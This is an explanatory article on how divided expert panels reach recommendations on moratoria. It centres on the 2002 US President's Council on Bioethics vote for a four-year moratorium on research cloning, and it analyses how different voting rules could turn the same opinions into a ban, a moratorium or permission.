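# How divided expert panels reach recommendations on moratoria for biotechnologies and AI

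## What is a moratorium, and what can an advisory panel recommend?

A moratorium is a temporary ban on an activity, lasting until a set date or until a stated condition is met. Governments and companies consider moratoria when a new technology raises moral or safety worries, and they often ask a panel of outside experts for advice first. Such panels have advised on human cloning, embryonic stem cells, the editing of human embryos, research on dangerous viruses and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Panel members often disagree, sometimes about whether the activity is wrong in itself.

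In 2002, seventeen members of the US President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, recorded their views on cloning human embryos for research. Seven would have permitted it at once with regulation, seven would have banned it, and three favoured a moratorium. Yet ten of the seventeen went on to recommend a four-year moratorium, according to the council's report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). This is partly because of how votes combine and partly because a moratorium may commit its supporters to little.

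### Bans, moratoria and permissions

The President's Council on Bioethics considered permitting an activity, with or without regulation, and prohibiting it, indefinitely or for a limited time. An indefinite prohibition is a permanent ban, which has no end date but lasts only until someone removes it, as a later legislature can by repealing the statute. A prohibition for a limited time is a moratorium. A pause is any temporary halt, whether the law or a funder imposes it or researchers adopt it voluntarily.

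Permission with regulation lets the work proceed under rules such as licences, prior review and limits on what researchers may do. The council noticed that this option is ambiguous about whether the rules must exist before the work starts or can develop alongside it. Some of the seven members who chose "permit now" wanted strict regulations and a means of enforcing them in place first. If no regulations exist yet, that position halts the work until they do, so it is a pause with an end condition even though it is called "permit now".

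A time-limited permission allows an activity until a set date, after which the activity must stop unless somebody renews the permission. The executive order that created the council (Federal Register, 2001) set the same kind of limit, ending the council after two years unless the President extended its term.

Any measure with an end date needs an expiry rule, which determines what happens if nobody acts by then. The council first described its moratorium as a prohibition with a mandatory review after, say, five years, when legislators could renew it, make it permanent or abandon it. That description didn't specify what would happen if the review never took place. Under the final recommendation, the moratorium would lapse if Congress did nothing within the four years.

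| Option | What researchers may do meanwhile | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | None of the activity | The ban stays |
| Moratorium that lapses | None of the activity | The activity becomes legal |
| Moratorium that continues | None of the activity | The halt stays |
| Permission with regulation | The activity, under rules | The permission stays |
| Time-limited permission | The activity, until the end date | The activity must stop |

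A lapsing moratorium and a time-limited permission both postpone the final decision and set a date for revisiting it. They differ in what may happen before that date and in who benefits from inaction after it. If an evenly split legislature passes nothing, research becomes legal when the moratorium lapses, and opponents need a majority to stop it. Under a time-limited permission, supporters need a majority for research to continue. Such a deadlock was a real possibility in 2002. Nearly everyone opposed cloning children, but Congress had failed to ban it in 1998 and again in 2001–2002 because the two sides could not agree on what to do about research.

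An Israeli law shows that a ban with an expiry date can lapse by accident and still outlast its first term by more than a decade. The purpose clause of the 1999 law on cloning and the genetic manipulation of reproductive cells, as given in the collection of national laws headed *Middle East*, set "a prescribed period of five years" in which to examine the moral, legal, social and scientific questions. The legislature amended the law in 2004, 2009 and 2016. Judy Siegel-Itzkovich, reporting on the second renewal for the Jerusalem Post, described a committee chairman's anger that the government had brought the bill late, as it had the first time, because anyone who had tried to clone a human being in the gap would have gone unpunished. The committee nonetheless renewed the ban for a set period and declined to make it permanent. By then, or by 2016 at the latest, the law's stated purpose had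 also changed. In the later text of the State of Israel's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999), the aim is to prevent reproductive cloning, and that clause does not mention a period for study.

If a moratorium ends on a condition rather than a date, somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met. In March 2019, a group of scientists and ethicists called in the journal Nature for a global moratorium on germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Science News' *Pressing pause on gene editing*, a guide for classrooms, said the moratorium would last about five years. According to BioCentury's *Researchers call for global moratorium, not outright ban, on germline editing* (2019), it would last until an international framework set the conditions for use.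 If five years passed without a framework, the moratorium would be over by the first account but not by the second.

A moratorium can also combine the two devices. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that explicitly aims to build conscious AI, which could be repealed or amended sooner if new knowledge warrants it. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) support the proposal but list several questions it leaves open: when to begin, how long to continue, which research to include, and what findings would justify ending the moratorium early or extending it past 2050. Panel members who all agree to a "moratorium" may still disagree on these points.

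Pauses also differ in legal force. Dratwa and Prainsack (2019), in *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, distinguish moratoria that are law, such as Israel's, from those that a group adopts for itself. The Association of British Insurers promised not to use genetic test results, but its members could revoke that promise at any time. The best-known scientific case dates from the 1970s, when biologists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had safety rules. Manuel Jesús López Baroni treats that episode as the start of a distinct form of regulation, voluntary and temporary, and asks whether the law should make such declarations binding. Dratwa and Prainsack complained that they could not tell whether the signatories of the 2019 call, which described its moratorium as a voluntary pledge, wanted any enforceable law.

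A funding pause falls between a law and a promise, because the government stops paying for the work but doesn't forbid it. When the council wrote in 2002, the United States already had a moratorium on federal money for human cloning, but private laboratories could still proceed where state law allowed. A funding pause needs clear boundaries too. After the US government stopped funding certain risky virus studies, researchers pleaded to know which viruses and experiments the pause covered, according to *Research Ethics Roundup*, a digest from the research ethics association PRIM&R. The government's own biosecurity advisers also asked for clarification and urgent exceptions.

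### Advisory panels and how they conclude

An advisory panel is a group that an authority appoints to recommend a course of action but not to decide on it. In the United States, the President, Congress or a federal agency can create one. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service, count 1,021 such committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Congress required 58% of them by statute, and presidents created 3% by directive. The Act makes the committees' advice non-binding and requires a fair balance in their members' points of view. A President who receives a public report from a presidential committee must tell Congress either what action he proposes or why he will take none.

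Whoever appoints a panel's members has some influence over its conclusions. The *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013 text from the General Services Administration, which administers it) therefore calls for safeguards against improper influence by the appointing authority and by special interests. The President chose all the members of the 2002 council, up to eighteen under the executive order, and named its chair. The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public* recounts that critics were confident from the outset that he had stacked it with opponents of embryonic stem cell research. Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, has similarly complained that industry dominated the guidelines his group published in 2019.

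Panels commonly conclude by majority vote, and members who do not accept the result may record a dissent, usually with reasons. The President's Council on Bioethics named the ten members who supported a moratorium and the seven who dissented, set out both proposals in full and added personal statements from members on either side. Four of the dissenters also published *Harmful moratorium on stem cell research* in the journal Science (Rowley, Blackburn and colleagues, 2002). A vote shows how divided a panel is, but not whether the majority agree on their reasons. The council warned that supporters of the moratorium had different reasons and that some of them rejected arguments printed in its favour.

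Other panels seek a consensus text, which no member formally opposes. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a member can dislike a sentence and still let it stand. Agreement then depends heavily on wording. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, one of the signatories of the 2019 call, observed that almost everyone agreed it would be irresponsible to proceed with germline editing at that time, and that many who accepted a temporary prohibition were "spooked by the m-word". A text that leaves out the word "moratorium" may therefore gain the support of people who accept much of what a moratorium involves. However, it may also leave out the end date, the expiry rule and the question of enforcement, which a proposal for a moratorium would have had to address.

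A panel can also list the options without choosing one. The executive order allowed the council to offer "a variety of views" instead of a single position, and one chapter of its report lists seven policies, from professional self-regulation to a moratorium on all human cloning, with the arguments for and against each. The council could have stopped there. A list of options represents a divided panel accurately, but it leaves the whole choice to the official who asked for advice, and he may pick whatever he already preferred.

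### Two kinds of disagreement

Panel members can disagree about whether an activity is acceptable at all, or about whether there is enough evidence and adequate safeguards to proceed. Most of the council members who opposed research cloning objected to the activity itself. They thought it immoral to create human embryos for purposes that require destroying them, and no experiment would change their view. A few members approved of the research in principle but held back because they thought the evidence for the special value of cloned embryos was too thin, wanted regulators in place first, or were unwilling to alienate the many citizens who objected.

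Dratwa and Prainsack write that governments tend to use moratoria when nobody objects to a technology in principle, but it is unclear how to use it safely or whether to prohibit particular uses. Moratoria suit these cases because time can produce evidence and rules. It is much less clear that time can settle a moral question. The 2002 recommendation does not fit this pattern. The majority presented its moratorium to supporters of a permanent ban as a partial step toward their position and a chance to win others over. A member who expected research to follow and one who hoped to prevent it could therefore both vote for the same four-year moratorium.

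The two kinds of disagreement are not always separable. Rebecca Dresser, a lawyer on the council, held that embryos deserve special respect, and found this hard to reconcile with creating them purely as a research tool. But she could imagine studies whose benefit to patients would justify it. Her judgment depended partly on whether scientists could answer the same questions by other means, which is a factual matter. Evidence could therefore show whether a given study met her moral threshold. A panel that asks its members only whether they approve of an activity will not learn when their objections depend on evidence.

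A moral judgment does not determine a policy. The President's Council on Bioethics pointed out that a person may think cloning children is wrong and still not want the police involved in reproduction, and that someone with no moral objection to research cloning may want a moratorium until regulators are ready.

### The case for a pause, and the case against

The usual argument for a pause is that it gives time to gather evidence, write rules and hold a public debate. The council's majority expected four years of animal studies to show whether cloned embryos offered anything that adult stem cells or ordinary embryonic stem cells did not. It wanted regulations on how egg donors were treated and what happened to each embryo. It also thought the country had not yet debated the research properly, and that if the research went ahead after a real debate, no group could complain that the others had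 treated its views with contempt.

The majority also argued that scientists who want to do the research have little reason to help design limits while it is legal and unregulated, but a strong reason if it is temporarily illegal. This seems right, but it depends on how the moratorium expires. Researchers who are sure it will lapse can simply wait. If it continues by default, opponents of the research gain by obstructing the rules that would end it. Both sides have a reason to help design the rules only when renewal is possible but not certain.

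The minority answered that patients would go on dying of incurable diseases during a moratorium. The majority replied that the benefits were speculative. The minority did not claim they were certain, but saw uncertainty as a reason to do the research. Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist in the minority, argued in her statement for the President's Council on Bioethics that a moratorium is supposed to provide information, but only the forbidden experiments could provide it. Research on animals and spare embryos from fertility clinics, she wrote, would answer other questions. Her colleague Daniel Foster wanted to compare adult stem cells with those from clinic embryos and cloned embryos, an experiment that the moratorium would have ruled out.

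The strength of the objection depends on the scope of the moratorium. The council's moratorium would have stopped laboratory work. The 2019 proposal on germline editing would have stopped attempts to produce children but, as Hastings Bioethics Forum's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explains, allowed laboratory research, so scientists could still have gathered much of the evidence about safety. Blackburn's argument still applies to that proposal in part, because some things about an edited child cannot be known until one exists.

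Blackburn also feared that a moratorium could drift into permanence. If research had to wait for an elaborate new regulatory body, that body might never be created, and the delay would give opponents a "de facto ban" after they had failed to get one through legislation. This objection is strong against a halt that ends only when a condition is met, but weaker against one that lapses after four years. Even then, the Israeli law suggests that legislators may keep renewing a halt that has an end date. It is debatable whether those renewals count as drift, since each required a new vote.

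Finally, the work may move elsewhere. When the 2019 call appeared, Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, wanted an immediate international moratorium. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the CRISPR editing tool, replied that a moratorium would do little to stop scientists from editing heritable traits, according to the health-care research firm Advisory Board (2019). The council's majority had answered the same worry in 2002 by pointing to Michigan and Germany, which banned all human cloning and still had thriving biotechnology industries. That is thin evidence, because an industry can prosper while the few laboratories that a ban affects close or move abroad, and the majority conceded that some scientists might leave. Under a funding pause, the work can also move to private laboratories in the same country. A global moratorium would keep the work from moving abroad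 if the countries able to do it joined the moratorium and enforced it.

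## How did the US President's Council on Bioethics reach a four-year moratorium in 2002?

In a speech on stem cells on 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush promised a council to consider the ethics of new biomedical techniques. He created it by executive order on 28 November and let its members choose their own subjects. They began with human cloning, largely because Congress was already debating it. The House of Representatives had passed a ban on all human cloning in July 2001, and the Senate was considering several bills while the council worked.

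Bush appointed eighteen members. The chairman, Leon Kass, had trained as a physician and taught at the University of Chicago. Six others worked in biology or medicine, and the rest came from law, philosophy, Christian ethics, political and social science, and journalism. The council's votes add up to seventeen because one member, the Yale law professor Stephen Carter, took no position. Kass told a reporter that Carter had attended part of the February meeting and missed those in April and June, according to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Fifth Meeting Transcript* (2002). He insisted that Carter had simply not participated, rather than abstained.

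### Why research became part of the question

All seventeen members of the President's Council on Bioethics opposed reproductive cloning, which means making a cloned embryo to bring a child to birth, and wanted Congress to ban it permanently. Two earlier national reports had found it unsafe for the time being, but the Council argued that the safety objection might never go away. More than 90% of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy in other mammals had failed to produce a live birth, the surviving animals often had deformities, and the members thought nobody could ethically carry out the human experiments that might improve on this. They also had objections that did not depend on safety, such as parents choosing a child's entire genetic makeup in advance, though they gave these different weights.

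The members agreed about cloning to produce children, but they could not write a law on that subject alone. Research cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos for study, begins with the same step as reproductive cloning. A technician puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. If Congress banned that step, it would stop the research as well. If it banned only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb, it would tacitly accept that researchers could create such embryos, and would oblige them to destroy the embryos or face prosecution. Kass explained this difficulty on 20 June 2002, according to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Fourth Meeting Transcript* (2002). He told the council that he and Robert George, a fellow member and Princeton professor of jurisprudence, had agreed about eighteen months earlier to try drafting a bill that banned reproductive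 cloning and did not address research, and that this was very hard to do.

Kass and his staff started from four policies for each of the two uses of cloning, research and producing children: allow it without regulation, allow it with regulation, forbid it for now, or forbid it permanently. That gave sixteen combinations, many of them absurd, such as forbidding the research while allowing the unregulated cloning of children. Seven remained, and Kass read them out that morning.

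| Option | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-regulation | No federal law | No federal law |
| 2. Ban plus silence | Ban | Neither endorsed nor restricted |
| 3. Ban plus regulation | Ban | Permission with regulation |
| 4. Regulation of both | Permission with regulation | Permission with regulation |
| 5. Ban on both | Ban | Ban |
| 6. Ban plus moratorium | Ban | Moratorium |
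| 7. Moratorium on both | Moratorium | Moratorium |

### The debate of 20 June

Francis Fukuyama, a political economist, immediately asked for a mixture of options 6 and 3: a moratorium whose declared purpose was to give the government time to set up a regulator. He worried about precedent, in particular that once scientists could take cells from embryos, they would ask within a few years to take organs from fetuses, though he did not think an embryo had the moral status of an infant.

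Rebecca Dresser, the lawyer, thought that option 3 was already "a de facto moratorium". Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, explained that the council could list a licence among the requirements for research, and since no licensing authority existed, nobody could begin until Congress created one. This persuaded Fukuyama to drop his mixture in favour of option 3. He reasoned that if research could not start without a regulator, there would be a real incentive to set one up. Under an ordinary moratorium, he thought, the interest groups might never agree on the rules, and everything would be legal again when the term ran out.

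Sandel also objected to option 6 on moral grounds. He argued that anyone who thinks destroying an embryo is like killing a child should support a ban, because a moratorium implies that the practice may prove acceptable later. Daniel Foster, a physician, made the same complaint to Gilbert Meilaender, a professor of Christian ethics who opposed all human cloning, and said he would respect a plain refusal more than a compromise. Meilaender replied that if he supported a moratorium, he would mean it as a refusal, although he might have to defend that refusal again four years later. He thought people could vote for the same policy without endorsing each other's reasons.

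Meilaender was consistent in voting for a temporary ban when he could not get a permanent one. But Sandel was talking about how the public would interpret a moratorium, and a member cannot control that by explaining his vote. To address this, the council printed a warning that its members had different reasons for their votes.

Mary Ann Glendon, a Harvard law professor, doubted that the choice between a ban and a moratorium mattered much, since a legislature can revisit any statute. Charles Krauthammer, a newspaper columnist who opposed research cloning, said that when legislators return to the subject, a ban puts the burden of proof on those who want to lift it, while a moratorium puts it on those who want a ban. He preferred the ban (option 5) but could live with the moratorium (option 6), because he was willing to argue the issue again.

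Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist, had already argued that morning that a moratorium would forbid the experiments that could inform a decision. Kass said cloned embryos offered mostly promise so far, and asked her why they should not take four or five years to see what animal studies and other kinds of stem cells could do. She answered with an example from her own field, an enzyme that is important in human cancer but plays a very different role in mice. Janet Rowley, a geneticist, added that most American biomedical scientists had been under a moratorium for years, because they depended on federal money and could not get it for embryo research. Her point weakens the claim that waiting produces evidence, since the council still lacked the evidence it wanted after those years. Kass could still answer that the animal experiments he had in mind did not need human embryos.

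Paul McHugh, a psychiatrist, came to the meeting inclined towards a moratorium after reading a draft of the policy chapter, but he changed his mind during the day as he thought about his patients. He reasoned that any discovery would need years of clinical trials before it reached them, and that a regulator would take four to six years to set up. In his view, option 3 would therefore allow as much time for debate as a moratorium, without a decision to stop research. Krauthammer asked what researchers could do in the meantime, and McHugh said they would have to wait for licences. Kass objected that option 3, as he read it, set a few conditions and did not create a regulator on the British model, but he accepted that the council could rewrite it.

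Meilaender did not want the two options merged. He thought that regulation under option 3, however strict, would settle that the research would go ahead and leave only its conditions to discuss, so people who opposed it in principle would have nothing more to contribute. A moratorium under option 6 would let them keep arguing against the research.

Kass then argued at length for option 6. He cared most about banning reproductive cloning, which Congress had twice failed to do. A moratorium, he said, would allow Congress to ban the cloning of children without approving the creation of embryos for experiments. He thought official approval would be worse than the existing situation, in which private laboratories could do the work but the government had never endorsed it. Sandel pointed out that option 3 would also ban reproductive cloning, and that people would go on debating the embryo whichever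 policy Congress adopted, because the council was not the Supreme Court.

The meeting ended without a vote. Kass noted that opinion was gathering around option 3 on one side and option 6 or 7 on the other, and said members could sign their names once the positions had been drafted.

| Member | Position on 20 June | Final position in July |
|---|---|---|
| Leon Kass | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Mary Ann Glendon | Comfortable with a moratorium | Moratorium |
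| Charles Krauthammer | Ban, but could live with a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Gilbert Meilaender | Ban, but open to a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Alfonso Gómez-Lobo | Open to a ban or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Robert George | Against destroying embryos, chose no option | Moratorium |
| William Hurlbut | Sought stem cells without embryos, chose no option | Moratorium |
| Rebecca Dresser | Saw little difference between options 3 and 6 | Moratorium |
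| Francis Fukuyama | Permission with regulation | Moratorium |
| Paul McHugh | Permission with regulation | Moratorium |
| Elizabeth Blackburn | Permission with regulation | Permission with regulation |
| Daniel Foster | Permission with regulation | Permission with regulation |
| Michael Gazzaniga | Agreed with Blackburn | Permission with regulation |
| William May | Wanted strict regulation and limits on commerce | Permission with regulation |
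| Janet Rowley | Permission with regulation | Permission with regulation |
| Michael Sandel | Permission with regulation | Permission with regulation |
| James Q. Wilson | Absent | Permission with regulation |

### From 7–3–7 to 10–7

The final report appeared three weeks later. In it the members first recorded what they thought of each use of cloning taken by itself:

| | Permit now, with regulation | Moratorium | Ban |
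|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Research cloning | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The members then had to choose a policy for both uses together, and they supported only two proposals. Seven backed permission with regulation, and the other ten backed the moratorium. Assuming that nobody who wanted to permit the research now voted to halt it, the ten must have included all seven members who favoured a ban, so most of the majority would have preferred a stricter policy. The President's Council on Bioethics did not name the members in each column of the table, but judging by their statements in June and July, the three who had favoured a moratorium were probably Dresser, Fukuyama and McHugh.

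Those three decided the result. Had Fukuyama and McHugh kept to the position they took on 20 June, and everyone else voted as they did, the council would have recommended permission with regulation by nine votes to eight. With Dresser as well, the majority would have been ten to seven in the other direction. (Different ways of counting the same opinions could also have changed the outcome, even if nobody had moved.)

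McHugh gave his reasons when the council released the report on 11 July. He had no objection to using the cells, because he did not regard the product of cloning, at its earliest stage, as a human being. But researchers would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of human eggs, and he feared that some women would become "egg factories". He also worried that researchers might want to grow the embryos further to harvest organs, and that errors in a cloned child's genome might pass to its descendants, as the mutation behind Huntington's disease does in the families he treated.

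The first two worries are reasons to regulate before research starts, which option 3 would also have required under the interpretation McHugh had accepted in June. The third concerns reproductive cloning, which both proposals would have banned. McHugh wanted a moratorium to draw public attention to these problems. He was sorry to slow science, but he did not return to his earlier point that a moratorium would make patients wait longer than regulation would. Fukuyama did not speak in the round of members' comments that morning or contribute a personal statement to the report, so his reasons are harder to establish.

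### The two proposals

The majority of the President's Council on Bioethics asked Congress to ban reproductive cloning permanently and to prohibit the creation of cloned human embryos for four years, in private as well as public laboratories. The Council suggested putting these in two clauses, with the permanent ban making it unlawful to transfer a cloned embryo to a womb. The four-year prohibition would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Kass had defined a moratorium this way on 20 June, when Michael Gazzaniga, a neuroscientist, looked up the word and wondered whether supporting one committed him to going ahead afterwards.

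Some of the majority's reasons depended on the moratorium being a law. If the government only withheld funding until regulations existed, the majority argued, private companies could carry on. A legal moratorium would also keep cloned embryos out of laboratories, so nobody could divert one to a fertility clinic. The majority also wanted the government to use the four years to review embryo research, the genetic testing of embryos and the genetic modification of eggs and sperm, with a view to a permanent agency for the whole field. It thought the debate over cloning was the wrong occasion to settle what people owe to embryos, and Kass envied the British for having a general embryo law that could cover cloning.

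The council had no particular argument for choosing four years. "Four is a number less than some wanted and more than others wanted," Kass told the press. During the June meeting he had spoken of four or five years, and Fukuyama of two or three. Lori Knowles of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, had told the council the same morning that Britain published its first expert report on the subject in 1984 and passed its law in 1990. Rowley attributed this six-year gap to the politics of legislation rather than the difficulty of building a regulator. Whatever the reason, four years would have been a tight schedule for a country that had not yet begun. The moratorium would lapse whether or not the rules were ready, an outcome Fukuyama had warned against in June.

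The minority's "permit now" proposal would have allowed research only once regulations and the means to enforce them were in place. The regulations included licences and prior review for every project, a register of all cloned embryos, a ban on selling them, and a fourteen-day limit on their growth. If Congress had passed this proposal but not set up a regulator, the research would have remained illegal even after the majority's moratorium had expired.

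The seven who would permit the research did not all agree on this point. According to a footnote to the 7–3–7 table, some of them would have let the regulations develop as the research proceeded. In her statement for the Council, Blackburn did not want to wait for a new regulatory body and thought that careful application of existing rules would be enough. The two camps therefore disagreed about whether research could start immediately, whether Congress should declare in advance that it was acceptable, and what should happen if the government failed to regulate it.

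The minority had a good argument about scope. Private laboratories could legally create embryos by ordinary fertilisation purely for research, and the majority's proposal would not have stopped them. If the moral boundary is creating embryos for experiments, it is hard to see why Congress should halt the work with cloned embryos and leave the rest unregulated. The majority answered that the general review would make people who objected to cloned embryos defend their view about all embryos, but that only postpones the inconsistency.

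### What four years could change

Dresser expected the four-year moratorium to produce better evidence and wider agreement. In her statement for the President's Council on Bioethics, she wanted scientists to explain which questions they could answer only with cloned embryos, and she wanted a review group that included people with different beliefs about the embryo. An earlier panel had already failed to settle the matter. In 1994 a majority of a National Institutes of Health panel accepted the creation of embryos for the most serious research, but President Clinton rejected its advice. When the Council's report was released, Dresser added that the minority's proposal did nothing about the lack of federal funding, without which little of the basic research was likely to happen. If she was right, four years of prohibition would do less harm than patients' advocates feared. Rowley concluded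 instead that Congress should lift the funding restriction and set up a regulatory board at once.

Robert George's position did not depend on further evidence. He argued in a statement, which the philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo also signed, that an embryo is a complete human organism that directs its own growth, unlike an egg or a sperm. If people deserved respect only once they could actually reason, he argued, a six-week-old baby would not deserve it, since it cannot yet do anything mentally that other animals cannot, and people who reason better would have greater rights. He concluded that respect must rest on the capacity to reason that humans have from the start and develop later. Foster replied in his own statement that an embryo of five or six days has no organs, feels nothing and cannot develop without implantation. He also thought it far from certain what any embryo might become,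 since perhaps half of all naturally conceived embryos die early. Gazzaniga argued against equating a fertilised egg with a person because identical twins can form from one embryo for about two weeks. George answered that a flatworm is a single animal even though each half can become a whole one.

None of these arguments depends on an experiment that someone might finish by 2006. A moratorium offered George and Meilaender time to persuade. Meilaender told the council in July that he had once believed he could never care for other children as he did for his own, and that ten years as a foster parent had proved him wrong. He thought that moral feelings can change, and that either side's might prove to be the unreliable ones. That is a better reason for delay than most people who are certain of their position can offer, but it doesn't help determine how long the delay should be.

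William Hurlbut, who taught human biology at Stanford, suggested a third use for the moratorium. Scientists might find a way to alter the cloned cell so that it produced stem cells but could never develop as an embryo, which even people who regarded embryos as inviolable could accept. George said in June that if this were realistic within a few years, some supporters of the research might be willing to wait. Foster doubted the schedule, and Gazzaniga called the idea "nutty". Blackburn thought it worth considering, but pointed out that such a method would be very hard to develop without the disputed kind of nuclear transfer. A ban on creating cloned embryos might therefore have hindered work on a technique that could resolve the dispute.

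### Did the moratorium come late?

The result caused a dispute over how the council had reached it. In Science, Stephen Hall (2002) reported that two members had changed their stated positions after the June meeting, and Blackburn said that the moratorium option had been introduced late.

The transcripts support the first claim. Fukuyama and McHugh both favoured option 3 at the end of the 20 June session but signed the other proposal. Dresser's shift was smaller, since she had never seen much difference between the two. When a USA Today reporter asked on 11 July whether anyone had changed his mind, Kass called the discussion "a roller coaster" and agreed that some people had, at least about how the country should proceed. Members of a deliberative council can properly change their minds, but the public could not follow these changes because the decisive ones took place between the two meetings,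 while the staff were drafting and members were choosing which text to sign.

Blackburn's claim needs more qualification. Two of the seven options that Kass read out on 20 June contained a moratorium, McHugh had seen the idea in a draft before he arrived, and Blackburn herself spent part of that morning attacking it, so nobody added the moratorium after the last debate. But the council held twelve sessions on cloning, mostly about the science and the ethics, and only the last two, both on 20 June, were about public policy. The members had one day to discuss in public the policy that ten of them would recommend. At the end of that day they had not agreed on the moratorium's length, and Kass was unsure whether its supporters would choose option 6 or 7.

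### How others read the split

Kass expected newspapers to write that the council had failed to reach consensus, and he told the press that this would be a misunderstanding. "There was no desire to produce consensus here in the first place," he said. The report's preface likewise says that Bush had told the council it need not look for consensus, and that the members preferred clear arguments on several sides to "a single, watered-down position".

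Because the council had no consensus, each side could claim a majority by counting the three members who favoured a moratorium as its own. Gazzaniga said at the report's release that a majority had no ethical problem with research cloning and differed only over how fast to proceed, which adds the three to the seven who would permit the research. Krauthammer said that a majority had recommended that scientists not cross the moral barrier, which adds them to the seven who wanted a ban. Gazzaniga's count also assumes that the three approved of the research in principle, although Dresser, who was one of them, had written that she found it hard to reconcile with respect for embryos.

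Sandel emphasised that the council had not endorsed the ban that the House had passed. He and Krauthammer thought this disproved the charge that Bush had packed the council to get a ban. Their argument is partly convincing, because a president who wanted the council to recommend a permanent ban could easily have appointed two more opponents of research cloning. But it does not show that the appointments had no effect, since ten members still supported a prohibition and appointing two or three different people would have reversed the result.

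The ten members of the majority supported the moratorium for different reasons. Joe Palca of National Public Radio took it to be a period for working out how to do the research ethically. Kass corrected him, saying that some of the ten wanted that, but that Meilaender hoped to use the four years to persuade McHugh that the cells were an embryo and that nobody should use them.

Bush spoke against both uses of cloning in April, before the council had finished its work, and Gazzaniga complained in his statement for the council that the President's opinions had "appeared fully formed". A Boston Globe reporter asked Kass whether he was prepared for Bush to reject the recommendation, since it was not the President's position. Kass said that he had not discussed the report with Bush and would not urge the recommendation on him. He also denied that a moratorium contradicted Bush's view, since it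 would prohibit all human cloning for a time.

The moratorium could take effect only if Congress enacted it. In the transcript of the President's Council on Bioethics, Kass said that neither of the council's proposals matched the alternatives before the Senate. The more permissive Senate alternative did not require strict regulations before research began, as the minority's proposal did, and the Senate alternatives also lacked the majority's four-year limit. Kass hoped that the moratorium might offer senators a way past their deadlock, but the council reported to the President, and on the day of the release it had no immediate plans to send copies of the report to Congress.

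## Why can the same votes produce a ban, a moratorium or permission?

Once the council had divided 7–3–7 over research cloning, nobody needed to change an opinion for ten members to recommend a moratorium. The seven who favoured a ban only had to prefer a moratorium to permission. Under other procedures the same opinions could have led to permission, to a ban or to no recommendation, and with seventeen votes it is easy to work out each result by hand. (All seventeen wanted to ban reproductive cloning, so "permission", "moratorium" and "ban" refer here only to research.)

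The President's Council on Bioethics published how many members favoured each option, but not their second choices. Most voting rules need both, so the example depends on three assumptions. The first is that members who favoured permission would have preferred a moratorium to a ban, since it would stop research for four years rather than permanently. The second is that members who favoured a ban would have preferred a moratorium to permission, which fits with their signing the majority's proposal. The third is that the three who favoured a moratorium would have preferred permission to a ban. This is the least certain. Fukuyama and McHugh, who were probably two of the three, had argued for permission with regulation in June, but nobody asked them to choose between permission and a permanent ban.

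| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Permission | Moratorium | Ban |
| 3 | Moratorium | Permission | Ban |
| 7 | Ban | Moratorium | Permission |

### Five ways to count the same rankings

The results below include the case in which the three moratorium supporters prefer a ban to permission.

| Voting rule | If the three rank permission second | If the three rank a ban second |
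|---|---|---|
| One-to-one votes | Moratorium beats each rival 10–7 | Moratorium beats each rival 10–7 |
| First choices only | Permission and ban tie at 7; moratorium gets 3 | The same |
| Elimination of the lowest | Permission wins 10–7 | Ban wins 10–7 |
| Points (2, 1, 0) | Moratorium 20, permission 17, ban 14 | Moratorium 20, ban 17, permission 14 |
| Two-thirds majority (12 votes) | Nothing passes | Nothing passes |

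When the panel votes on two options at a time, the moratorium beats permission because the seven ban supporters join the three moratorium supporters. It beats a ban because the seven permission supporters join the same three. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other one-to-one a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such an option should win.

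If each member names one option and the most votes win, the moratorium comes last and the other two options tie. The chair might break the tie by choosing the ban, even though it loses to both of the other options in one-to-one votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a similar example with 21 voters, in which a candidate wins with eight first choices although the other thirteen voters rank that candidate last. The result also depends on how the ballot divides the options. The seven members who favoured permission disagreed about whether regulations had to come first, so listing their two positions separately would have split their vote and the ban would have won with seven votes.

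An elimination rule drops the option with the fewest first choices and passes its supporters' votes to their second choices. Here it drops the moratorium, even though the moratorium would have beaten either permission or a ban in a head-to-head vote. The moratorium's three supporters then decide the result. Permission wins if at least two of them prefer it to a ban. Otherwise, the ban wins. The same can happen in an election. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government describes a race in which 55% of voters prefer Purple to Red and 70% prefer Purple to Blue. From those figures, Purple is the first choice of only 25%, so an elimination rule would drop Purple first.

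Under the points rule, usually named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a member's first choice among three options gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. The moratorium is the only option that nobody ranks last. It gets two points from each of its three supporters and one from each of the other fourteen members, for a total of twenty.

Points and one-to-one votes can produce different winners. Suppose nine members favour permission and rank a moratorium second, three favour a moratorium and rank a ban second, and five favour a ban and rank a moratorium second. Permission has an outright majority, so it wins every one-to-one vote. But the moratorium gets 20 points to permission's 18, because eight members rank permission last. Someone who wants a panel to avoid what many members strongly oppose may prefer the moratorium, though the points don't measure how strongly anyone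 feels. A member who barely prefers permission to a moratorium gives the two options the same scores as one who thinks a moratorium would be a disaster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experts on voting are still divided between Borda and Condorcet.

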